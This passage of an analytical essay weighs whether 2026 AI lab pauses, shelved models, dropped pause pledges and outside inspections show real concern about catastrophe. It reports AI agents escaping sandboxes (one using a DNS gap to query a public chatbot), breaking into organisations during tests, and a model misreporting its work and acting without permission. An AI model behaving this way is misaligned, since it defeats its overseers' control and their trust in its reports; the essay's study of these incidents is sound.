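- OpenAI judged the gamble by its average result and expected no other benefit.

| What OpenAI feared | Loss it counted (L) | Lowest probability that justifies the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Another break-in, with lawsuits and lost customers | $10 billion | 6% |
| The ruin of the company | $100 billion | 0.6% |
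| A catastrophe for society | $10 trillion | 0.006% |

OpenAI had just suffered a break-in, so a 6% chance of a worse one is a modest estimate, and a company that thought extinction impossible could easily make it. The last assumption is also generous. If $200 million of the cost bought security that OpenAI needed anyway to protect its own secrets, every figure in the last column falls by two-thirds.

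Almost any company would stop and repair its systems after such an attack. If a worried lab would have paused 95% of the time and an unworried one 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. An observer who began with a 30% probability that OpenAI was seriously worried should raise it only to 34%.

### Caution before anyone was hurt

The delay to Astra is more informative, because Astra wasn't involved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. The framework required it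 to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but OpenAI had written that rule itself.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged it safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two of its reasons. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test where people tried to trick it into helping with hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, which gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, after an attack that its earlier safety measures had failed to prevent.

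An unworried lab might have announced a similar delay in August, when journalists and officials were watching OpenAI closely. But it could also have postponed the release quietly, without revealing that it had built a dangerous hacking tool. If a worried lab would have acted as OpenAI did 80% of the time and an unworried one 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the observer's estimate that OpenAI is worried rises from 30% to 46%. It is unclear how much OpenAI sacrificed, because it had never announced a release date.

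Anthropic's decision in April to let only a few vetted companies use Mythos was also a precaution, since no customer had yet caused a disaster with it. Whether it was expensive depends on what those companies paid and how many others would have bought access. OpenAI similarly gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. A lab can therefore restrict a model because it fears misuse and still expect to make money from the restriction, since defenders will pay for a tool that attackers can't get.

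Limiting who can buy a model also doesn't control what it does inside the lab. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including the newer Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic then halted outside hacking tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Like OpenAI's August pause, this came after the damage, and a company with no fear of extinction would also want to prevent more break-ins.

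### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run was searching for information about a blogger in an offline copy of the web. When it couldn't find the answer, it discovered that the system that translates website names into addresses could still reach the internet, and it used this route to question a public chatbot. After its first successful question, a test about the capital of France, it sent 18 more, most of which contained clues from its task.

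This was a much smaller incident than the July attack, and OpenAI's monitoring detected it. But the run should have stopped automatically and didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI on its decision to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved, although its training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

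OpenAI reacted so strongly to some questions sent to a chatbot that it must at least have been worried about what a more capable agent might do with the same gap. It had also promised better controls a month earlier, and a second embarrassment would have hurt the company. OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own agents try to escape, and they found previously unknown flaws in software that other companies also rely on.

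OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company described the pause as lasting 11 days, but that counts from the incident on 20 September. OpenAI stopped the other work only later, so the wider pause was shorter. It also launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week after the incident, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

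### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The new version was better at complicated work and less likely to give up, but it sometimes misreported what it had done, and it carried on without permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

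OpenAI lost less revenue than it might seem when it shelved the finished GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference. Its main product, GPT-6 Astra, had gone on sale only weeks before, so the company lost only the extra revenue from an upgrade. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, which may help it build later versions of GPT-6.

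Customers also don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so a company unworried about catastrophic risk might have cancelled it too. The same flaws would be alarming in a much more capable system, so researchers who fear losing control of AI look for them. An observer would have learned more if OpenAI had shelved a model for a fault that customers wouldn't notice, such as an ability to recognise when it was being tested.

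Meta's delay is the hardest to interpret. In September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was using the delay to argue against industry-wide limits, which gave him a reason to describe even an ordinary delay as a safety decision.

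The four tests from the second section give the following results:

| Decision in 2026 | Was it costly? | Would an unworried lab do it? | Was it a free choice? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | Lost sales, perhaps offset by publicity and high prices | Possibly, to avoid blame for customers' attacks | Apparently | Yes, companies know whether they can buy it |
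| OpenAI's August pause | Yes, but nobody outside knows how much | Almost certainly | Only partly, since its systems weren't secure | Mostly from OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI delays Astra | At most about four weeks of sales | Perhaps, but more quietly | Yes, apart from its own policy | The release date, but not the original plan |
| OpenAI's September pause | Less than 11 days of research | Probably, so soon after July | Mostly | Poorly, since the restart stayed private |
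| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The extra sales from an upgrade | Probably | Yes | The missing release, but not the test results |
| Anthropic halts tests and some training | Several weeks of some work | Almost certainly | Only partly | Mostly from Anthropic's own account |
| Meta delays Muse | Unknown | Yes, companies often launch late | Yes | The reason rests on Zuckerberg's word |

None of these decisions does well on all four tests. But Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, the delay to Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra each came before the model involved had done any reported harm outside the company.

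### Lawsuits, politics and reputation

OpenAI's lawyers had their own reasons to welcome restraint. Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents the week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public and knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him calling the July attack the result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues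 OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the claims.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the penalties would total at most $200,000 for each defendant, so the orders and the lost profits are the larger threat to OpenAI. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that every major lab has identified the same problem. He also listed what OpenAI had done since the attack, including strengthening safeguards and publishing reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

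The suit came too late to cause the pauses, but OpenAI could have foreseen it as soon as it discovered the attack, and safety measures taken in August would help its defense in November. Fear of a lawsuit explains the two training pauses well but the Astra announcement poorly. Bonta argues that OpenAI worked with models it knew to be dangerous, and the company's public statement that Astra was Critical could help him prove what it knew. A lawyer concerned only with future lawsuits would probably have preferred to delay Astra more quietly.

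Government pressure is a weaker explanation for the Astra delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily, and Trump publicly opposed a slowdown in September. Congress and the states were pressing OpenAI harder, but about past failures, and none had ordered it to hold back a model.

Concern for reputation before a share offering is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic's actions than for OpenAI's. Anthropic paused its riskier training in August, published its prospectus in October and sold shares in November, so it had an interest in showing investors that it had dealt with the break-ins. Altman had said in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, but the company still needed investors and business customers, who would want to know that its agents were under control.

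California's lawsuit may eventually produce better evidence than any of the pauses, because courts can make companies hand over internal messages. The most useful messages would be from late May, when one team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, and nobody outside the company was watching. If managers kept the runs going because they didn't want to fall behind, that would support Bonta's account. If the team's report never reached anyone who could stop the runs, they continued because of poor communication, which reveals little about what OpenAI's leaders believed.

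## What happens to safety promises when they become costly to keep?

A lab that promises to delay a future model gains goodwill from staff, customers and lawmakers immediately, but gives up nothing until the delay begins. Observers therefore learn little about the lab's beliefs from the promise itself, and much more from whether the lab keeps it once doing so requires a sacrifice.

Suppose that pausing would cost a lab $10 billion, and that breaking its pledge to pause would cost it $2 billion in lost trust. In the earlier notation, with R for the price of breaking the pledge, the lab keeps its word if

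epL + R ≥ C

If the lab breaks the pledge, an observer can conclude that p, the lab's estimate of the risk, is below (C − R)/(eL). With $100 billion at stake and a pause that would halve the risk, the limit is 16%. If the lab thinks its rivals would carry on, so that its own pause would remove only 2% of the risk, the limit is 400%. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, the observer then learns nothing about the lab's estimate from the broken pledge.

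Making a pledge to pause costs a lab much less than keeping it. If a lab thinks there is a 5% chance that it will ever have to pause, the pledge has an expected cost of $500 million for a lab that means to keep its word and $100 million for one that means to break it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, each with its own security and testing requirements, loosely copying the system used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever their abilities outpaced its safety measures. It promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It also wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models wouldn't make the same risk acceptable in its own.

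The policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic could then loosen its rules, but only in consultation with governments. The exception grew over the next two and a half years.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause | When it could carry on anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell short of the model's level | An extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
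| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | A rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it clearly led the field, or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards | In every other case |

The middle row comes from a footnote that few people seem to have noticed. Williams and Freund trace it through the policy's successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. As late as May 2025, Anthropic still introduced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

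Anthropic had also weakened or dropped smaller promises just before it would have had to keep them, though its explanations were reasonable. In 2023 it committed to define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its level 3 protections, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by outsiders was the more likely danger.

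Anthropic did keep its main level 3 promise. It couldn't rule out that its newest models could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, so it installed software that blocks requests for such help, even though it couldn't show that the danger was real. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this took work from teams across the company and sometimes annoyed customers by blocking harmless questions. He doubts that Anthropic would have done it without the policy. Anthropic (2026) describes the costs as reasonable, so this shows that the company keeps promises when the costs are moderate.

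### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says that if Anthropic stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now publishes one list of what it will do whatever happens, such as keeping its level 3 protections, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as securing models against theft by governments. It won't commit to carrying out the second list on its own.

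Anthropic also says that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous, so crossing a threshold wouldn't have persuaded other companies or governments that the danger was real, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

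A lab might drop a pledge like this because it was no longer afraid, because it thought that stopping alone was useless, or because it was still afraid but unwilling to make the sacrifices the pledge required. There is little sign that Anthropic had become less afraid. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and Amodei's public warnings grew stronger during 2026. Karnofsky doesn't think today's models carry a high risk of catastrophe, but he says that wasn't the reason for the revision.

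The new policy fits the view that pausing is useless if competitors continue, because Anthropic still promises to pause in situations where a pause would work. It says it will delay development if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor near that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe. A "highly capable" model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. These promises are also easy to make, because Anthropic itself judges whether it leads, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

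The argument has a weakness, though, because rivals could also have overtaken a cautious lab in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped to develop the idea of such policies, suggested an escape clause for that case when it first proposed them, so Anthropic knew of the problem when it wrote its pledge. The company says it had hoped governments would be cooperating by the time the difficult thresholds arrived. That may be true, but Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation weren't recent news by 2026. The change was that the next level was close, and he thought meeting its requirements would mean pausing, potentially for years. Most likely, Anthropic thought a lone pause would be very expensive and do almost no good, and it probably acted on the second point only because the expense was near. By the formula above, a lab in that position would drop the pledge however much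 it feared catastrophe.

Williams and Freund point out that the collective-action argument can't explain why Anthropic didn't promise a minimum number of safety staff, or a board vote before it released any model above a certain ability. Such measures demand little of a company and work whether or not rivals copy them. Karnofsky's general answer is that rigid promises about a fast-changing field can force a company to spend effort on the wrong things. He prefers published goals that are "ambitious but achievable". The new policy requires these, along with regular reports on the risk from Anthropic's models. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

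### The pressure not to find danger

Karnofsky is also unusually frank about how the old pledge affected the people who had to apply it. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, its own rules would have forced it to slow down or stop, which would have done huge damage to its business. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

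A lab can have a perfect record of keeping its pledge to pause because it never admits that a model has crossed the danger threshold. If fear of having to pause makes a lab less likely to announce a crossing, its silence is weaker evidence that its model is below the threshold. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model has crossed it. If the lab would announce 90% of crossings, hearing nothing lowers an observer's estimate to 9%. If it would announce only half, hearing nothing lowers the estimate only to 33%.

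Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change, but came to think that honesty was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't have kept. They already doubted that the company would ever pause. They worry that publishing a report that admits to an unacceptable risk, and then releasing the model anyway, won't alarm the public the way a real pause would have.

Other people felt deceived. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that its pledge was binding, but he says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom and always expected the policy to change a great deal. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in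 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and a commenter complained that hardly anyone had mentioned how much the family stood to gain from the coming share sale.

If the critics are right about what staff told them, the pledge helped Anthropic recruit people and earn trust for more than two years, and the company dropped it before keeping it required any sacrifice. OpenAI got a similar benefit from its promise of 20% of its computing power.

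Karnofsky goes further and predicts that no frontier lab will ever slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's delay of Astra under its own framework is a partial counterexample, though the delay was short.

### The other labs' pledges and the AI Safety Index

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. That was ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, so Anthropic can't be the only cause, although one of the index's reviewers blamed it for undermining safety frameworks "across the board".

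For the index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged them, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

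| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The lowest grades are in the last column, which covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy, and gave them credit mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

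The institute also concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, meaning that their leaders reassure the public about safety while the companies' business decisions and lobbying conflict with those reassurances. This is evidence that the reassurances are unreliable. It is weaker evidence that the leaders' warnings are insincere, because an executive who fears AI may well exaggerate how much his company is doing about the danger.

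The index has weaknesses, and the institute is not a neutral judge. It campaigned for the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and the index's 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. At least two of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur and David Krueger, founded groups active in the AI safety debate. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether those reviewers marked more harshly than the academics.

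The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose. It can't always distinguish a lab that takes few precautions from one that doesn't talk about them, and it has to assume that official reports are true. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators. The overall grade also includes watermarks on AI-generated content, users' privacy and military contracts, none of which measures fear of extinction. An unworried company that documents its policies well could therefore score higher than a worried one that discloses little. The index is more useful for tracking specific changes, such as the weakened pledges, which anyone can verify by comparing the old and new documents.

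### Promises to governments

Labs have also made promises to governments, including eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. These covered areas such as testing before release, security and research on risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies against a detailed rubric, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. On the promise to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

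Protecting weights is expensive, so we would expect that pattern if companies keep only the promises that cost little. But companies also have good reason not to describe their defences in public, and the study could give credit only for what they published. The safest inference is that outsiders couldn't confirm that the companies had kept this promise, which made it easy to make.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Williams and Freund count 12 companies that have adopted frameworks so far. According to the Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had one, but Mistral and Z.ai still had none 16 months after the deadline.

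Writing a document was the easier part of what the companies promised in Seoul. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. This pledge to pause had no exception for careless rivals, so Anthropic's version 3.0 and the other companies' competitor clauses are hard to reconcile with it. No government has penalised any of them for this, so R in the formula is close to zero for promises made at summits.

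### Asking for laws and opposing bills

A lab's response to actual bills is better evidence of what it believes about catastrophic risk than its refusal to pause. A lab that fears catastrophe could still think pausing alone is useless because its competitors would carry on, but a law would bind them too.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophes. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it personally, although the Safety Index describes his company, xAI, as largely silent on other policy. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. A lab worried about catastrophic risk could reasonably have opposed the bill, because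 a state law can't bind Chinese developers and the threat of lawsuits might have hurt careful companies too.

SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires much less. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and whistleblowers are protected. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI opposed it, according to the Safety Index, then began to argue for "reverse federalism", under which states would pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. Suppose a worried lab would oppose a bill this mild 20% of the time and an unworried one 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.4, so an observer who began with a 30% probability that OpenAI was seriously worried should lower it to 15%. If she raises the 20% to 40%, because she thinks a worried lab might well oppose any state law in the hope of getting a federal one, her estimate falls only to 26%.

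The index also reports that OpenAI changed its position on Illinois legislation within a month. One of the Illinois bills, SB 315, requires independent audits, which are harder to satisfy with a well-written document. Support for some other bills would reveal very little about whether a lab fears catastrophe. For example, an early version of California's SB 813 offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a private body certified them, and a lab that had never worried about catastrophe might want that protection.

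Support for federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is the hardest position to interpret. A lab could support it because it is worried about catastrophic risk and wants one strong rule for everybody, or because it is unworried and wants a weak national rule to cancel stronger state rules. We can tell which by whether the lab insists on strict national rules before the state laws disappear.

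Political donations from AI labs and their leaders support different positions on regulation. The index lists OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited sums) that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Greg Brockman is one of its largest donors. He co-wrote November's essay with Altman, so either his views have changed or he wants national limits but not state ones. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

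The index's reviewers contrast the public concern of Google DeepMind's Hassabis with Google's lobbying, which they call "largely uncooperative on policy". Hassabis doesn't control Google's lobbyists, so the lobbying is better evidence about Google than about him.

Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that, if Anthropic believed its own collective-action argument, it should campaign harder for strong regulation. It has since moved in that direction, and by October it was promoting a draft federal bill that would let regulators block the release of a dangerous model. An opinion column in Zeteo attacked the draft because this power would apply only to models that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The columnist's reading of this as permission to kill up to 50 people is unfair, because SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophe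 and ordinary law still covers smaller harms. The bill might still burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, but a lab that wanted only that advantage would have little reason to let officials block its own releases.

### A promise kept at a price

The same week it dropped its pause pledge, Anthropic kept another promise at considerable cost. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, but the company refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It lost a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other military contractors.

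The $200 million contract was small, equal to about two days of Anthropic's spending on computing power later that year. But the dispute with the government could have cost Anthropic far more, and an unprincipled company would probably have found wording that satisfied the Pentagon. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept real losses to keep a promise.

It also shows that Anthropic doesn't always apply the reasoning that ended the pause pledge. Other companies were willing to serve the Pentagon, and the Safety Index reports that xAI had committed to military work "without ideological constraints". Anthropic refused even though its refusal was unlikely to stop the armed forces from getting what they wanted. It seems to believe that it must not take part in surveillance or autonomous weapons, whatever rivals do, but that it should try to reduce the total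 catastrophic risk, even if that means building AI.

Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence that it fears extinction. Someone could object to mass surveillance as an abuse of power while believing AI is perfectly controllable. Amodei argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose targets without a person, which is a concern about their limitations. Anthropic also said it wanted to keep working with the military within the limits it had set.

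Those limits turned out to be narrow. In June 2026 an interviewer pressed Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the index, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person had made the final decision. A company that can't see how a customer uses its model has to rely on the customer to report any violations.

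## Does letting outsiders test and inspect show real concern?

Much of what outsiders know about the labs' tests, pauses and incidents comes from the labs. A lab can let outsiders check its accounts by giving them access. On 12 September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to admit embedded evaluators with the same access as an employee. Their companies have since set out the terms, so observers can compare the two men's promises with what the companies delivered.

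### What inspection costs and what it earns

A lab that admits inspectors risks exposing its secrets. Evaluators may need to see how the lab trained a model to judge whether it is safe, and rivals would want the same information. The lab also loses time, because its engineers have to explain their systems and it may have to delay a release until the evaluators finish. And the evaluators may publish something embarrassing, which a state attorney general could quote in court.

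Customers and investors may trust a lab more if it allows outside testing and inspection. The lab also gains influence over future rules, because lawmakers often copy existing arrangements. If something later goes wrong, its lawyers can point out that independent experts had checked its work.

A hypothetical example shows when accepting inspection distinguishes a worried lab from an unworried one. Suppose a lab would lose $100 billion in a disaster, a full inspection would remove 1% of the risk by finding faults the lab had missed, and a limited inspection would remove 0.4%.

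| $ billion | Evaluators see everything and publish freely | The lab limits access and edits the report |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked secrets | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Staff time and delay | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Embarrassing findings | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Trust, influence and legal cover | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| **Total for an unworried lab** | **−0.20** | **+0.05** |
| Lower risk of disaster, for a lab that puts it at 25% | +0.25 | +0.10 |
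| **Total for a worried lab** | **+0.05** | **+0.15** |

Both labs accept the limited inspection, so accepting it doesn't show whether a lab is worried. Only the worried lab accepts the full inspection. But accepting the full inspection is worthwhile only for a lab that puts the risk of disaster at 20% or more, so a lab that seriously feared a 5% chance would refuse it too.

The figures also assume that both labs expect the same embarrassment from an inspection. But a lab that sincerely thinks its models are harmless expects inspectors to find nothing, and without the $0.2 billion cost of embarrassment it would break even on a full inspection. A worried lab has more reason to fear what inspectors will find. Accepting inspection is therefore partly a sign that a lab thinks it has nothing to hide, rather than that it is worried.

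Once one lab has let outsiders inspect it, a rival that refuses also looks suspicious. If refusing would then cost an unworried lab $0.3 billion in lost trust, it would accept even the full inspection. Altman made his promise after Amodei did, so it is weaker evidence of concern. Amodei had a different incentive, since Anthropic was two months from selling shares and investors' trust was unusually valuable to it.

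### What the evaluators asked for

Six days after the promises, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It gives an outside standard for judging both labs, with five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent. A lab shouldn't own them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
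2. Labs should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to a lab's board, and a lab should redact only for a limited time, to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Labs shouldn't be able to punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
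5. Evaluators should have the access of a lab's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Customers' data is an exception.

Some signers had an interest in these terms because they came from METR, Transluce or SecureBio, three nonprofits that now assess Anthropic or OpenAI, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. Many others signed too, including Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks of AI as a normal technology and doubts the more dramatic predictions. Both people and labs can want labs inspected without expecting a catastrophe.

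### Anthropic and METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the main terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

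Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

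Anthropic gives its other evaluators much less access than METR. It is setting up three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Whether Faculty meets the letter's first condition depends on how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

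Anthropic didn't offer METR these terms at first. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. A company's demands in private negotiations are better evidence of its wishes than a public promise, and both labs at first wanted more control than "employee-like access" suggests. Anthropic's later concession is evidence in its favour, though the coming share sale gave it a reason to settle.

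### A finding without its evidence

Redaction rights can matter more than access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what happens when evaluators see a lot but can publish only some of it. It was published on 5 November but came from an older, separate arrangement, so it doesn't test the October terms.

METR used interviews with Anthropic staff and about 11 weeks of internal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It concluded that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR drew on informal Slack polls, in which staff using the best internal model rated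 themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster.

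A lab would hide that roadmap whether it was worried about speeding up the race or unworried and trying to stay ahead. The letter's time limit on redactions would help distinguish the two kinds of lab. Once rivals have discovered a trade secret, it loses its value and the safety reason for hiding it no longer applies. If Anthropic still refused to publish the evidence then, neither of McCandlish's reasons would explain the refusal.

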